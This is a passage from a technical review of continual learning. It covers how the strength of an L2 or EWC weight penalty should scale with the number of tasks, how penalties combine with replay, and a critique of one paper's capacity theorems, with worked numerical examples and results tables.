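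A λ that suits 100 tasks is too weak for 1,000. Karpel and colleagues prove that if the tasks vary and λ stays fixed, the loss eventually rises as more tasks arrive. In this model the rise is slight and levels off. The loss rises because the final weights fit the latest tasks a little better than the rest, and those tasks make up a shrinking share of the average. If all tasks share the same true weights and λ is optimal for each number of tasks T, the loss falls steadily as T grows.

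### Checks on digits, and a recipe

To test the T/ln T scaling outside the theory, Karpel and colleagues built a two-class problem from MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Every task used the same 500 training images but different labels. In one version, each task used the correct labels with a random 20% flipped. In the other, each task's labels came from a slightly different labeling model, again with 20% flipped at random. They trained both a linear model and a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on each version, and the best λ grew roughly as T/ln T in all four cases.

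The experiment supports the growth rate, though it covers only changes in the labels, since the images never change.

The formula did not predict the exact values of λ. In a related linear experiment on MNIST, the best measured λ differed from the formula's value by what looked like a constant factor. The theory assumes independent inputs, but neighboring pixels are correlated. After the researchers whitened the images, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance, the formula's values fitted almost perfectly. For ordinary data, the formula is therefore a poor way to calculate λ from scratch but a reasonable guide to how λ should change with T.

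In practice, they recommend tuning λ on a short sequence and scaling it up in proportion to T. For 1,000 tasks, a user would tune on 10 and multiply the result by 100. This drops the logarithm because the unknown quantities inside it may matter more than T does.

Scaling λ in proportion to the number of tasks can overshoot. Going from 10 to 1,000 tasks adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the denominator, which hardly matters if the denominator is already 30. But in the example with Tr(Σ) = 1, the denominator rises from 2.2 to 6.8, so λ\* grows only 33-fold, from 5.4 to 176. Proportional scaling would give 540, and at that strength the model still has about 11% of its squared starting error after 1,000 tasks, compared with 0.1% at 176. Tuning at two short lengths, such as 10 and 40 tasks, would show how fast the optimum grows.

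### Why other theories give different answers

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, recommend a much weaker penalty. They also study linear regression with an L2 penalty anchored at the previous weights, but their labels contain no noise and one set of weights solves every task. The tasks can otherwise be anything, and they arrive in random order. For k tasks, the recommended fixed strength is

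λ = R²(ln k − 1),

where R² is the largest curvature of any task. With this λ, the expected training loss over all tasks is at most 5‖w₀ − w\*‖²R² ln k / k, where w₀ is the starting point and w\* the shared solution. The best bound for training without a penalty shrinks only like 1/k^(1/4).

For inputs like those of Karpel and colleagues with α = 0.6, R² is about 3.1 times d. On their scale, the recommended λ is about 11 for 100 tasks and 19 for 1,000, compared with 26.5 and 176 for noisy tasks with Tr(Σ) = 1.

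The main reason for the gap is noise. When every label is exact, each task adds a correct constraint on the shared weights and there is nothing to average out. In Karpel and colleagues' model, the best λ falls to zero when there is neither label noise nor variation between tasks. Levinstein and colleagues still need some penalty because their guarantee covers the worst possible collection of tasks, whereas Karpel and colleagues average over random ones. Their guarantee is also an upper bound, so a different fixed λ might do better.

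Levinstein and colleagues get a better bound, 20‖w₀ − w\*‖²R²/(k + 1), by raising λ during the sequence. On task t it is

λ_t = (13R²/3) · (k + 1)/(k − t + 2).

For k = 100, λ starts at 4.3R² and ends at 219R². No method can shrink the worst-case loss faster than 1/k, so this rate is optimal. The improvement over a fixed λ is small for short sequences. With ‖w₀ − w\*‖²R² = 1, the bound at 100 tasks is 0.20 for the increasing λ and 0.23 for a fixed λ, and at 1,000 tasks the bounds are 0.020 and 0.035. Using no penalty and taking fewer gradient steps on each successive task achieves the same rate.

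Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, analyze the opposite case, with label noise and different true weights for each task but no penalty. Their model has more weights than examples and fits each task exactly. With p weights, n examples per task and noise variance σ², the noise adds

pσ²/(p − n − 1) · (1 − r^T), where r = 1 − n/p,

to the average error after T tasks. For p = 50, n = 30 and σ² = 1, this reaches 2.46 after three tasks and settles at 2.63. This is the fixed floor described earlier for training without a penalty, which further tasks never reduce. In a larger model the floor is lower and takes longer to reach. With p = 500 it is 1.07, and after ten tasks the noise term has covered less than half of the way there.

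Karpel and colleagues recover this result by letting λ go to zero in their formula. In their model, a penalty lowers the floor to about v_z/(2λ), which is 0.02 at λ = 26.5.

#### When the number of tasks is unknown

Both the T/ln T formula and the rising schedule require knowing the number of tasks in advance. Letting the penalty grow with what the model has already learned avoids this requirement. Huszár's correction to elastic weight consolidation does this by adding up the importance values from past tasks, so if every task has the same curvature, the penalty strength grows in proportion to the number of past tasks.

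*Continual Learning with Extended Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2020) uses a rule of this kind without tuning. After T tasks, it weights the penalty for the old tasks by T/(T + 1) and the new task's loss by 1/(T + 1), so the penalty's weight is T times the loss's.

Zhao, Su and Yang (2025), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression*, choose λ greedily. For each new task, they pick the value that minimizes the average error over the tasks so far, keeping all earlier values fixed. This may not minimize the final average error. In simulations with 20 noisy tasks that shared the same true weights and input distribution, the average error fell steadily as tasks arrived. Dividing every λ by 20 raised the error, and earlier tasks took longer to start helping with new ones. The greedy rule uses the true error, which a real learner cannot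 compute.

### Tuning without the old data

A user normally chooses a setting such as λ by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out data. In continual learning the held-out data come only from the current task, so they can be used to measure how much a penalty slows learning but not how much forgetting it prevents. A search on the current task alone therefore tends to favor a weak penalty.

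Many published results avoid the problem by tuning on held-out data from all tasks. *A continual learning survey* (2019) argues that this violates the continual learning setting and makes results look too good. When the survey repeated an earlier experiment on a sequence of image recognition tasks, it could reproduce the original results only with lower learning rates, which the earlier work had found by searching over all the validation data. The penalty methods forgot less at those rates. A low learning rate acts as a mild penalty, so tuning it on data from old tasks also violates the setting.

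*Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that respects the restriction, based on the survey's proposal. At the start of each task, the user trains without a penalty, searches for the best learning rate and records the accuracy as a reference. The gap between this reference and the penalized model's accuracy measures intransigence, so the user can choose the strongest penalty with a tolerable gap. The chosen λ is the starting value for the next task. The procedure does not measure forgetting and can only limit how much accuracy the penalty takes away on the new task.

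Another option, proposed in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024), is to choose settings on one sequence of tasks and report results on another, such as two separate sets of 100 ImageNet classes. This is a fairer test of a method, but it helps a user choose λ only if a value that works well on one sequence also works well on the next.

### Adjusting the strength to measured drift

In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) found in one experiment that a good λ did not carry over. They trained only LoRA weights, small matrices added to the layers of a frozen image classifier. The test sequence was 50 tasks of two classes each from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. They compared fixed L2 penalties, anchored at the previous task's weights, with their own method, which changes the strength during training. The fixed penalty is c‖θ − θ_A‖²,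 so c is half of λ in the usual notation.

| Penalty | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, c = 0.01 | 1.3 | 59.2 |
| Fixed, c = 0.1 | 36.1 | 55.9 |
| Fixed, c = 0.3 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| Fixed, c = 1 | 56.4 | 11.1 |
| Fixed, c = 3 | 51.9 | 11.3 |
| Fixed, c = 10 | 52.2 | 11.1 |
| STABLE | 62.3 | 12.1 |

With c = 1 on 100 tasks from ImageNet-R, accuracy was 38.8%, compared with 73.1% for STABLE. Because c was not retuned for that sequence, the result shows that a fixed strength transfers badly, but not how well a properly tuned one would have done.

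STABLE sets a budget for the distance ‖θ − θ_A‖. During the first task there is no penalty, and the method estimates the budget from the typical size of the weight updates near the end of that task. From the second task on, it measures the distance after every step. If the distance is more than 5% over budget, λ rises, and it rises faster if the weights have exceeded the budget repeatedly. If the distance is more than 5% under budget, λ shrinks by a factor that depends on the shortfall. The method has its own setting for how quickly λ reacts, but changing it 60-fold moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

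In the inspected training runs, the weights' distance from the anchor jumped just after each switch to a new task. The penalty then strengthened, pulled the weights back and weakened again. By the end of a task, the distance was only 0.08 to 0.10, within the budget of 0.20. Without a penalty, it leveled off at 5 to 16 times the budget. The strong early pull counters the stability gap, and the weaker pull later gives the model room to learn. This fits the table, in which STABLE forgets about as much as the best fixed penalty and gains its extra six points by learning new tasks better. A simpler version that keeps the weights within a fixed radius of the anchor reached only 54.6% at its best radius.

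Distance is only an indirect measure of forgetting. Li, Coppola and colleagues tested how well it tracks forgetting by measuring the margin on old examples, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. They prove that if scores change at most in proportion to distance, the loss of margin is also at most proportional to distance. Loss of margin and forgetting rose together after the three task switches they examined, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Nobody has yet tested the method with a deliberately unusual first task, which would distort the budget for all later tasks.

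A learner that keeps some old examples can measure forgetting directly. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (Shah, Arya and colleagues, 2026) introduces COLD, a method that keeps a running total of how far the loss on stored examples has risen beyond an allowed amount. The larger the total, the more the replayed data counts in training. Raising a single setting, V, tightens the guarantee on new tasks but loosens the limit on forgetting. The paper's bounds also get worse as consecutive tasks differ more. COLD does not penalize changes to the model's weights.

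Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, apply a similar idea to language models. Before fine-tuning, they record the model's average output entropy on a set of general instructions. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. During fine-tuning, they set the weight on replayed instructions to a base value plus a constant times the current deviation from that average, within fixed limits.

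Wu and colleagues tested whether entropy gives early warning by fine-tuning a model with 0.6 billion weights under 32 combinations of learning rate and data mix. The entropy deviation after 20 steps had a correlation of −0.617 with accuracy after 150 steps on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Early deviation accounts for a little over a third of the variation in later accuracy. With a correlation of this size, the reported p-value of 0.014 corresponds to about 15 runs, not 32, so the evidence may be weaker than 32 runs would provide. Because entropy can also stay constant while the model's answers change, they treat it as a signal for the controller and not as a guarantee against forgetting.

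## Combining a weight penalty with replay

A weight penalty and replay make different kinds of error, so using both could work better than using either alone. The penalty approximates the loss on all of task A's data, but the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from the anchor. Replay gives the exact loss at any weights, but only for the examples in memory. However, the penalty and the replay buffer often cover the same examples, which then count twice.

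### How a penalty errs over long distances

A logistic model with one weight w shows how a weight penalty can fail to approximate an old task's loss. Suppose every input in task A is 1 and 88% of the labels are 1. A's average loss is then lowest at w = 2, where its curvature is 0.105. A penalty with the same curvature matches A's loss close to w = 2, but not further away.

| Weight after training on B | True rise in A's loss | Rise according to the penalty |
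|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.52 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The penalty is within about 30% of the true value when the weight has moved by 1. When the weight has moved by 4, the penalty underestimates the damage by almost half in one direction and overestimates it by more than a factor of two in the other. Replaying a representative sample of A would give the values in the true column at any distance.

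Weights also describe what a network has learned only indirectly. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, point out that different weights can give the same outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes many weights but no predictions, yet it results in a large weight penalty. Their method, FROMP, therefore penalizes changes in the network's outputs on a few stored examples.

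FROMP stores the examples for which the loss has the highest curvature with respect to the network's output. In a two-class problem this curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so FROMP mostly stores examples close to the boundary between classes, where a small change in the network can change the predicted class.

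### Counting examples twice

The simplest combination adds both terms to the new task's loss:

L_B(θ) + L_replay(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

Suppose task A has 1,000 examples, 100 of them are in memory, and the importance values F come from all 1,000. The 100 stored examples then affect training twice, through their own loss and through the penalty. Near the old weights, the replay loss and the penalty together have about 1.1 times A's curvature. Many implementations also give the stored examples extra weight so that they represent all of A. If each counts ten times, the replay loss alone has about the right curvature, and the penalty doubles it.

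When the weight penalty and replay both cover the same examples from task A, the model holds on to A more firmly than joint training would, which makes new tasks harder to learn (intransigence). Computing the Fisher information F only from examples that replay does not represent, or reducing the penalty strength λ, corrects this.

The one-weight model from the two-task section, with curvatures h₁ and h₂ and a shift of size Δ, shows by how much. If replay reproduces a fraction r of A's curvature, the total pull towards the old weight is rh₁ + λ. Joint training has a pull of h₁, so the best penalty is

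λ = (1 − r)h₁.

With h₁ = h₂ = 1, the summed loss on both tasks is Δ²(1 + r²)/(2(1 + r)²) with replay alone and Δ²/4 with the best penalty added. The difference is what the penalty gains:

gain = (1 − r)²Δ²/(4(1 + r)²).

For Δ = 1 this gives:

| Fraction r reproduced by replay | Best λ | Summed loss, replay alone | Gain from the best λ | Summed loss if λ stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
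| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.260 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.274 |

At r = 0.5, the penalty gains a ninth of what it gains without replay. The gain still grows with the square of the shift, so matching the gain without replay would take a shift three times as large. The last column shows the effect of keeping a λ chosen without replay. Once r exceeds about 0.62, adding that penalty is worse than using replay alone.

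In a network with many weights, r differs from one direction to another. A few stored images may fix the weights completely in some directions and leave them free in others, so the best penalty has strength (1 − rⱼ)hⱼ in each direction j. An L2 penalty cannot match this because it has the same strength in every direction. The logistic example gives another reason to rely more on replay after a large shift, since the penalty's approximation of A's loss is least accurate when the weights have moved far.

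### Reconstructing the gradient of the old data

Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, derive the division of labor from a simple principle. If an added term has the same gradient as A's loss at every setting of the weights, training on B with that term is identical to joint training. For linear and logistic models they found a term that does this exactly:

Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, fᵢ(θ)) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ_A‖²

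The sum runs over all of A's inputs, ŷᵢ is the old model's prediction for input i, and ℓ measures how far the new output fᵢ(θ) is from that prediction. The other part is an L2 penalty anchored at the previous task's weights. Its strength δ is the weight decay used while training on A, so the penalty reproduces that weight decay and contains no information about A's data.

If the memory holds only some of A's inputs, part of the gradient is missing. Close to the old weights the missing part is approximately

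G_rest(θ − θ_A),

where G_rest is the curvature matrix of the examples outside the memory. This is also the gradient of a quadratic penalty, ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀG_rest(θ − θ_A). So the principle leads to replay for the stored examples and an importance-weighted penalty for the rest, with nothing counted twice.

#### Predictions or labels

This term replays the old model's predictions, while ordinary replay uses the true labels. The difference matters when the memory is small. Suppose a model predicts a single number w, and A has four examples with targets 0, 0, 0 and 4. The best w is the mean of the targets, 1. The memory holds only the example with target 4, and a penalty of strength 3, anchored at 1, stands in for the other three.

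Replaying the true target gives ½(w − 4)² + (3/2)(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1.75, so the model would move away from A's optimum at w = 1 even with no new task to learn. Replaying the model's own prediction gives ½(w − 1)² + (3/2)(w − 1)² = 2(w − 1)², which equals A's loss apart from a constant.

Khan and Swaroop compared their method with ordinary replay from the same memory and with full retraining. In one test, they trained a logistic model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using every digit except 9, then added all the images of 9. Their method stayed close to full retraining. In this and the other tests on small problems, it usually matched retraining with 2 to 5% of the old data, while ordinary replay did much worse when the memory was small. The choice of memory may have put ordinary replay at a disadvantage, because they filled it with the examples closest to the class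 boundary, whose labels tend to be the least predictable.

A quadratic weight penalty based on A's curvature also did poorly when the new data were a whole new digit, but it did better when they were a random sample of the same kind as the old data. Khan and Swaroop attribute the failure to curvature that was calculated at the old weights and no longer applied at the new ones. This is the same error as in the logistic table above, and it became worse with a larger task shift.

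The results were weaker on color photographs. When they added a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images to a network trained on the other 90%, their method beat ordinary replay but still fell clearly short of full retraining, even with half of the old images in memory. Softening the old model's predictions, a common technique in distillation, brought it closer.

#### The combination for deep networks

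In a neural network, replaying predictions no longer reproduces the old gradient exactly. Khan (2024), in *How to Build Machines That Adapt Quickly*, shows why for squared error. The gradient of A's loss splits into two sums:

∇L_A(θ) = Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(θ)[fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θ_A)] + Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(θ)eᵢ

Here eᵢ = fᵢ(θ_A) − yᵢ is the old model's error on example i. Replaying predictions gives only the sum with the square brackets. In a linear model ∇fᵢ is constant, so the sum over the errors eᵢ is constant too, and the old weight decay balances it. In a deep network ∇fᵢ changes as the weights move, so the sum over the errors also changes, and computing it requires the true labels. This sum matters most for examples that the old model fitted badly.

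*Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the Past* (Daxberger, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) combines replay of predictions, replay of true labels and a quadratic weight penalty. If both kinds of replay use the same examples, weighted equally, they add up to ordinary replay, so separating them is useful only when they differ in examples or weighting.

Their largest test divided ImageNet at random into ten tasks of 100 classes, each with about 120,000 images. An 18-layer network learned the tasks in the task-incremental setting, with 200 to 10,000 stored images per task. The variants behaved differently as the memory grew:

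- **Replaying predictions only** did poorly with small memories. It improved until the memory held 3.8% of the data and then got worse, perhaps because every additional example contributes some of the error described above.
- **Adding EWC** raised accuracy when the memory was small, but did not help when it was large.
- **Adding replay of true labels as well** gave a large improvement at the biggest memory, 7.5% of the data.

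The full combination reached more than 80% of joint training's accuracy with less than 10% of the past data. Khan gives its absolute accuracy as 78%. The middle result fits the one-weight model, in which a penalty adds little once replay reproduces most of the old curvature.

### Replay, EWC and both on the same tasks

Simply adding a weight penalty to the replay loss can fail, so the two need to be combined carefully. Moser and colleagues compared replay, EWC and both together on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, using a six-layer network trained from scratch and the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Each batch contained as many replayed images as new ones. The "layered" version of EWC reduces the penalty from each layer to the next. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

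| Method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 500 images | 44.1 ± 1.2 | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 62.0 ± 2.7 |
| Replay, 2,000 images | 44.3 ± 1.4 | 72.5 ± 1.2 | 68.4 ± 3.1 |
| Replay, 6,200 images | 49.3 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 1.2 | 72.0 ± 1.1 |
| EWC | 57.2 ± 0.4 | 55.5 ± 0.9 | 45.3 ± 4.2 |
| Layered EWC | 59.8 ± 2.3 | 54.2 ± 3.8 | 43.1 ± 2.3 |
| Replay, 500 images, and layered EWC | 57.4 ± 0.5 | 59.3 ± 4.4 | 50.5 ± 1.7 |

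In Moser and colleagues' experiments, combining a weight penalty with replay never beat the better of the two methods used alone. They conclude that the two approaches work together because the combination beat replay alone at every memory size on the six-layer network, but layered EWC without replay did at least as well there. On the ResNets, adding EWC to 500 replayed images lowered accuracy by 6.5 and 11.5 points.

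One likely reason is the penalty strength. The combination used a strength of 200, which was the best value for EWC alone and the weakest value in the main search. The one-weight model predicts that the best strength is lower with replay, so a much weaker penalty might have helped, or at least done less harm. The penalty was tuned without replay, so the experiment does not show how well a retuned combination would do.

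Replay usually beats penalties, but the six-layer network is an exception. The 6,200 images take up about as much storage as the extra numbers EWC keeps for that network, so the memory comparison is fair. However, replay requires keeping raw data, which privacy rules may forbid.

### How much room each method leaves for learning

Replay and a weight penalty can preserve task A equally well but slow learning on later tasks by different amounts. In *Keep Moving*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with a separate output layer for each task. They varied the strength of each method and measured accuracy on the first and last tasks after all the training.

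Where the first task was well protected, replay and gradient episodic memory were more accurate on the last task than EWC, Synaptic Intelligence or distillation. Gradient episodic memory uses stored examples to block any update that would raise the loss on them.

Anthes and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the last hidden layer. The output layer for an old task depends only on certain directions in that layer's activity, so changes in other directions don't affect its answers. For example, if the output layer computes one score as h₁ − h₂, raising both activities by 5 leaves the score unchanged. Among methods matched for accuracy on the first task, those that learned new tasks better also allowed more change in these harmless directions. The penalties restricted harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

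Replay also slows new learning when the buffer is very large. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* that memory limits in research are often unrealistic, since storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month while a machine with eight graphics processors can cost over $30 an hour. When they trained on ten class-incremental CIFAR-100 tasks with increasingly large buffers, forgetting decreased, but accuracy on new tasks also fell and training converged more slowly.

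Each task has 5,000 new images. With the usual 20 stored images per class, the new images make up 74% of the training data by the tenth task. If the buffer keeps everything, they make up 10%, and most of each gradient comes from data the model already fits. Part of the fall in new-task accuracy may be less of a concern, because a class-incremental model with a small buffer tends to choose recent classes too often, which inflates its accuracy on the newest task.

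With ample memory, the problem is therefore intransigence (difficulty learning the new task) rather than forgetting, and an additional weight penalty would normally make it worse. Cho and colleagues' method nevertheless pulls weights back towards their earlier values. After a short period of training on the new task, it leaves the 20% of weights with the strongest and most consistent gradients unchanged and moves the rest halfway back to their values at the end of the previous task. This is the same averaging that an L2 penalty performs in a single step with ηλ = 0.5. Unlike EWC, the method uses the new task's gradients to choose which weights to pull back.

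The method then averages the weights over the rest of training. Cho and colleagues report that it matched or beat stronger baselines with a third to a quarter of their training compute, for both image classifiers and language models.

### Limiting the path as well as the destination

In the one-weight model, if replay reproduces all of A's loss, a penalty can't improve the final weight, because it is already the best one. Performance on old tasks can still drop temporarily during training. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that this stability gap remains substantial even with a perfect approximation of the joint loss. The old task's gradient is close to zero at its own minimum, so gradient descent at first follows the new task's large gradients.

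*Layerwise Proximal Replay* (2024) adds a proximal point method to replay, which discourages each update from moving the weights far from their values before that update. Because this reference point changes at every step, the method slows the weights without tying them to task A's solution. In online continual learning, where data arrive as a stream, it improved accuracy for different replay losses and buffer sizes. Accuracy rose substantially even when the buffer kept all past data.

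This result is consistent with the one-weight model, which describes only the point to which training converges. It means that some restraint on the weights can still be justified even with a perfect replay memory, particularly when training on each task is too short to converge.

### Guarantees for replay with a regularizer

Most theory on replay assumes linear models, but *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) covers nonlinear regression. It assumes that all tasks share one correct function, that the labels contain noise, and that each task's inputs are a transformation of the earlier tasks' inputs, as in rotated or permuted digits. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on the stored examples and the new task, plus a regularizer.

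With suitable weights on the tasks, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the fastest rate any method can achieve, where N is the total number of available examples, old and new. With equal weights on all tasks, the bound is still optimal if the memory keeps a constant fraction of every task's data.

The relative weight given to old and new examples affects accuracy. Suppose two tasks share one unknown constant, and each label equals that constant plus noise of variance 1. The memory holds 100 examples of the old task, and the new task has 1,000. Averaging all 1,100 labels estimates the constant with an error variance of 1/1,100, or about 0.0009. Giving the two tasks equal weight makes each old label count ten times as much as a new one and raises the variance to about 0.0028.

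Earlier bounds similar to those of Peng and colleagues grew with a distance between the tasks' input distributions. If the new inputs are s times as large as the old ones, that distance is proportional to s² − 1, which is 99 for s = 10. Peng and colleagues' bounds depend on s only through its logarithm, which is about 2.3 for s = 10. A large input shift therefore need not make replay much less reliable, provided that one function is correct for every task.

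The guarantee for weighted replay covers regularizers that do not depend on the data, such as weight decay. It does not cover a penalty anchored at weights learned from task A, because that penalty depends on A's data. A separate guarantee covers distillation. The result is also limited under target shift, where weighting tasks by their number of examples would favor the new task's answers over the old ones.

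### When replay increases forgetting

A guarantee on the worst-case error does not ensure that each additional stored example helps. In the following problem with three weights, replaying a single example makes forgetting worse, even though there is no noise and one set of weights solves both tasks.

Task A has two examples, the input (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and the input (1, 1, 0) with target 2. Task B has one example, the input (1, −1, 1) with target 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) fit all three. Training on A from zero weights gives (1, 1, 0). Each task's loss is half the squared error, summed over its examples.

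| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on A plus loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | (1.33, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Replay of (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Replay of (1, 1, 0) | (1.33, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Replay of both | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.5 | (1.29, 0.71, 0.29) | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| Replay of (1, 0, 0) and L2 penalty, λ = 0.5 | (1.12, 0.65, 0.35) | 0.035 | 0.050 |

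Training on B alone raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount. These changes cancel for the input (1, 1, 0), so the model still predicts 2. Replaying (1, 0, 0) holds the first weight at 1, which removes the cancellation and forces the second weight to fall further, so the prediction for (1, 1, 0) drops to 1.5.

When the replayed example is chosen at random, the average loss on A is 0.090, compared with 0.056 without replay. The loss falls to zero only when the memory holds both examples. More replay can therefore increase forgetting before reducing it, depending on which examples the memory holds and how they overlap with the new task.

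The L2 penalty removes most of the harm, but combining it with replay works barely better than using the penalty alone. A penalty built from the curvature of the missing example works much better. For the input (1, 1, 0), this penalty is ½(d₁ + d₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the first two weights. Adding it to replay of (1, 0, 0) gives exactly (1, 1, 1). The diagonal version, ½(d₁² + d₂²), gives the same answer here because it leaves the third weight, which task A doesn't depend on, free to change for task B.

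## Experiments that vary the size of the shift

The predictions so far come mostly from linear models and quadratic losses. To test whether a penalty helps a real network more after a larger shift, researchers can increase the shift in steps and train with and without the penalty at each step. Most published experiments do only part of this. Some vary the shift but leave out the unpenalized network, others vary only the penalty strength λ, and few retune λ at each shift size.

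### What "helps more" can mean

The answer also depends on the measure. In this invented example, a network learns task A and then a version of task B that differs from A by a small, medium or large amount. Accuracies are percentages averaged over both tasks.

| Shift | No penalty | Penalty | Joint training | Absolute gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94 | 96 | 98 | 2 | 50% |
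| Medium | 80 | 92 | 97 | 12 | 71% |
| Large | 40 | 55 | 95 | 15 | 27% |

The penalized network is most accurate after the small shift. The penalty raises accuracy by the most points after the large shift, and it closes the largest share of the gap to joint training after the medium one. Comparing these three measures requires an experiment that trains networks without the penalty, with the penalty, and jointly at every shift size.

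### Twenty sine waves

Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, come close to this design. They train a small feed-forward network on 20 sine-wave fitting tasks in sequence. Each new task raises the amplitude and frequency by a fixed step, and they tried steps of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. From the first task to the last, amplitude and frequency each rise by 1.9 with the largest step but by only 0.0019 with the smallest, which makes the tasks almost identical.

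The network trained for 500 passes over each task's data, and the researchers repeated each run ten times. They compared replay alone with replay plus an L2 penalty, but did not test L2 without replay. They plotted the forgetting cost, a weighted sum of the losses on all tasks so far, as an upper bound on what they call the network's "capacity". Despite the name, this capacity is a loss, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

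With replay alone, the cost jumped at the start of each new task and then partly recovered, a pattern called the stability gap. The cost worsened faster with larger steps across all four sizes. Adding an L2 penalty slowed this at every step size, but at a step of 0.1 the cost still rose very fast.

So adding L2 to replay can help in a small network, at least on this toy problem. It is unclear whether it helps more after larger shifts, because Chakraborty and Raghavan show the results only as curves and do not compare the gains between step sizes. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the anchor, the value of λ or a table of final costs. If the anchor was zero, the penalty was ordinary weight decay, and the improvement may have had little to do with protecting old weights.

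Loss curves can also give a false impression of how the gain from a penalty changes with shift size. In the one-weight model with equal curvatures, the best L2 penalty halves the summed loss at every shift size. For a shift of 0.1 the loss falls from 0.005 to 0.0025, and for a shift of 0.0001 it falls from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The gain would be visible only at the largest shift on an ordinary axis, but would look equally large at every shift on a logarithmic one.

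Part of the error may not come from forgetting. The paper does not say whether the network receives a signal that identifies the current wave. If it doesn't, this is a target shift, and even joint training can only fit the average wave. If only the amplitude changes, by a step δ per task, the best single fit to all 20 tasks has a mean squared error of about 16.6δ², or 0.17 for a step of 0.1 and 0.0017 for a step of 0.01. The error would therefore increase with step size even without forgetting, as it did in the experiment.

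Chakraborty and Raghavan also tested larger networks, without an L2 penalty or a graded shift. An image network that learned ten classes of handwritten characters one at a time needed increasingly large weight updates, and its cost rose slowly after each class. They also trained two language models, with 8 million and 134 million weights, on encyclopedia text, code, scientific papers and books in turn. The cost mostly rose with each new kind of text, even when 20% of the training data was replayed, and it was lower for the larger model.

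### Does the cost grow without limit?

Chakraborty and Raghavan also present theorems according to which capacity worsens without limit if the tasks keep changing, with or without a regularizer. If this were true in the sense they intend, a penalty could only delay the model's failure.

Their definition has three steps. Let εₖ be the lowest achievable forgetting cost on tasks 1 to k, and let Mₖ be the largest of ε₁ to εₖ. With K tasks in all, the capacity at task k is

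Cₖ = Mₖ + Mₖ₊₁ + … + M_K.

For example, if the lowest costs on three tasks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the running maximum M is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the capacity at the first task is 0.7.

Their first theorem gives a lower bound for Cₖ − Cₖ₊₁, the difference between one task and the next. The bound is the sum of two products:

- the sensitivity of the cost to the weights, times the size of the weight change
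- the sensitivity of the loss to the data, times the size of the task change

The second theorem assumes that these sensitivities and the task change stay above some fixed positive number, so the sum of the differences grows without limit as the number of tasks increases. The third theorem gives the same result from the task changes alone.

One problem is the definition, which makes the difference Cₖ − Cₖ₊₁ equal to Mₖ, a running maximum that can never fall. Once one task has a lowest cost above zero, the total must grow with every further task. A model whose cost stayed at 0.01 forever would reach a total of 0.2 after 20 tasks and 10 after 1,000, without getting worse at anything. An unlimited total therefore does not imply the conclusion that the model becomes unusable.

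The proof of the first theorem also contains a sign error. It correctly shows that Cₖ₊₁ − Cₖ is at most a positive quantity X. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives Cₖ − Cₖ₊₁ ≥ −X, but the paper has Cₖ − Cₖ₊₁ ≥ X. The corrected inequality is true but useless, since the left side is never negative. The other two theorems build on the incorrect version.

The assumptions are also doubtful:

- The proof requires the gradient of the cost to stay above a positive number at the best weights. At an ordinary minimum of a smooth loss, the gradient is zero.
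- The paper weights the tasks so that the forgetting cost stays bounded. The total can then grow at most in proportion to the number of remaining tasks, but the claimed lower bound grows with the square of that number. Both cannot hold for a long sequence.
- The proof uses the maximum steepness of the loss and of the regularizer as if it were a minimum. In the resulting formula, a stronger regularizer makes the cost grow faster, the opposite of what L2 did in the sine-wave runs.

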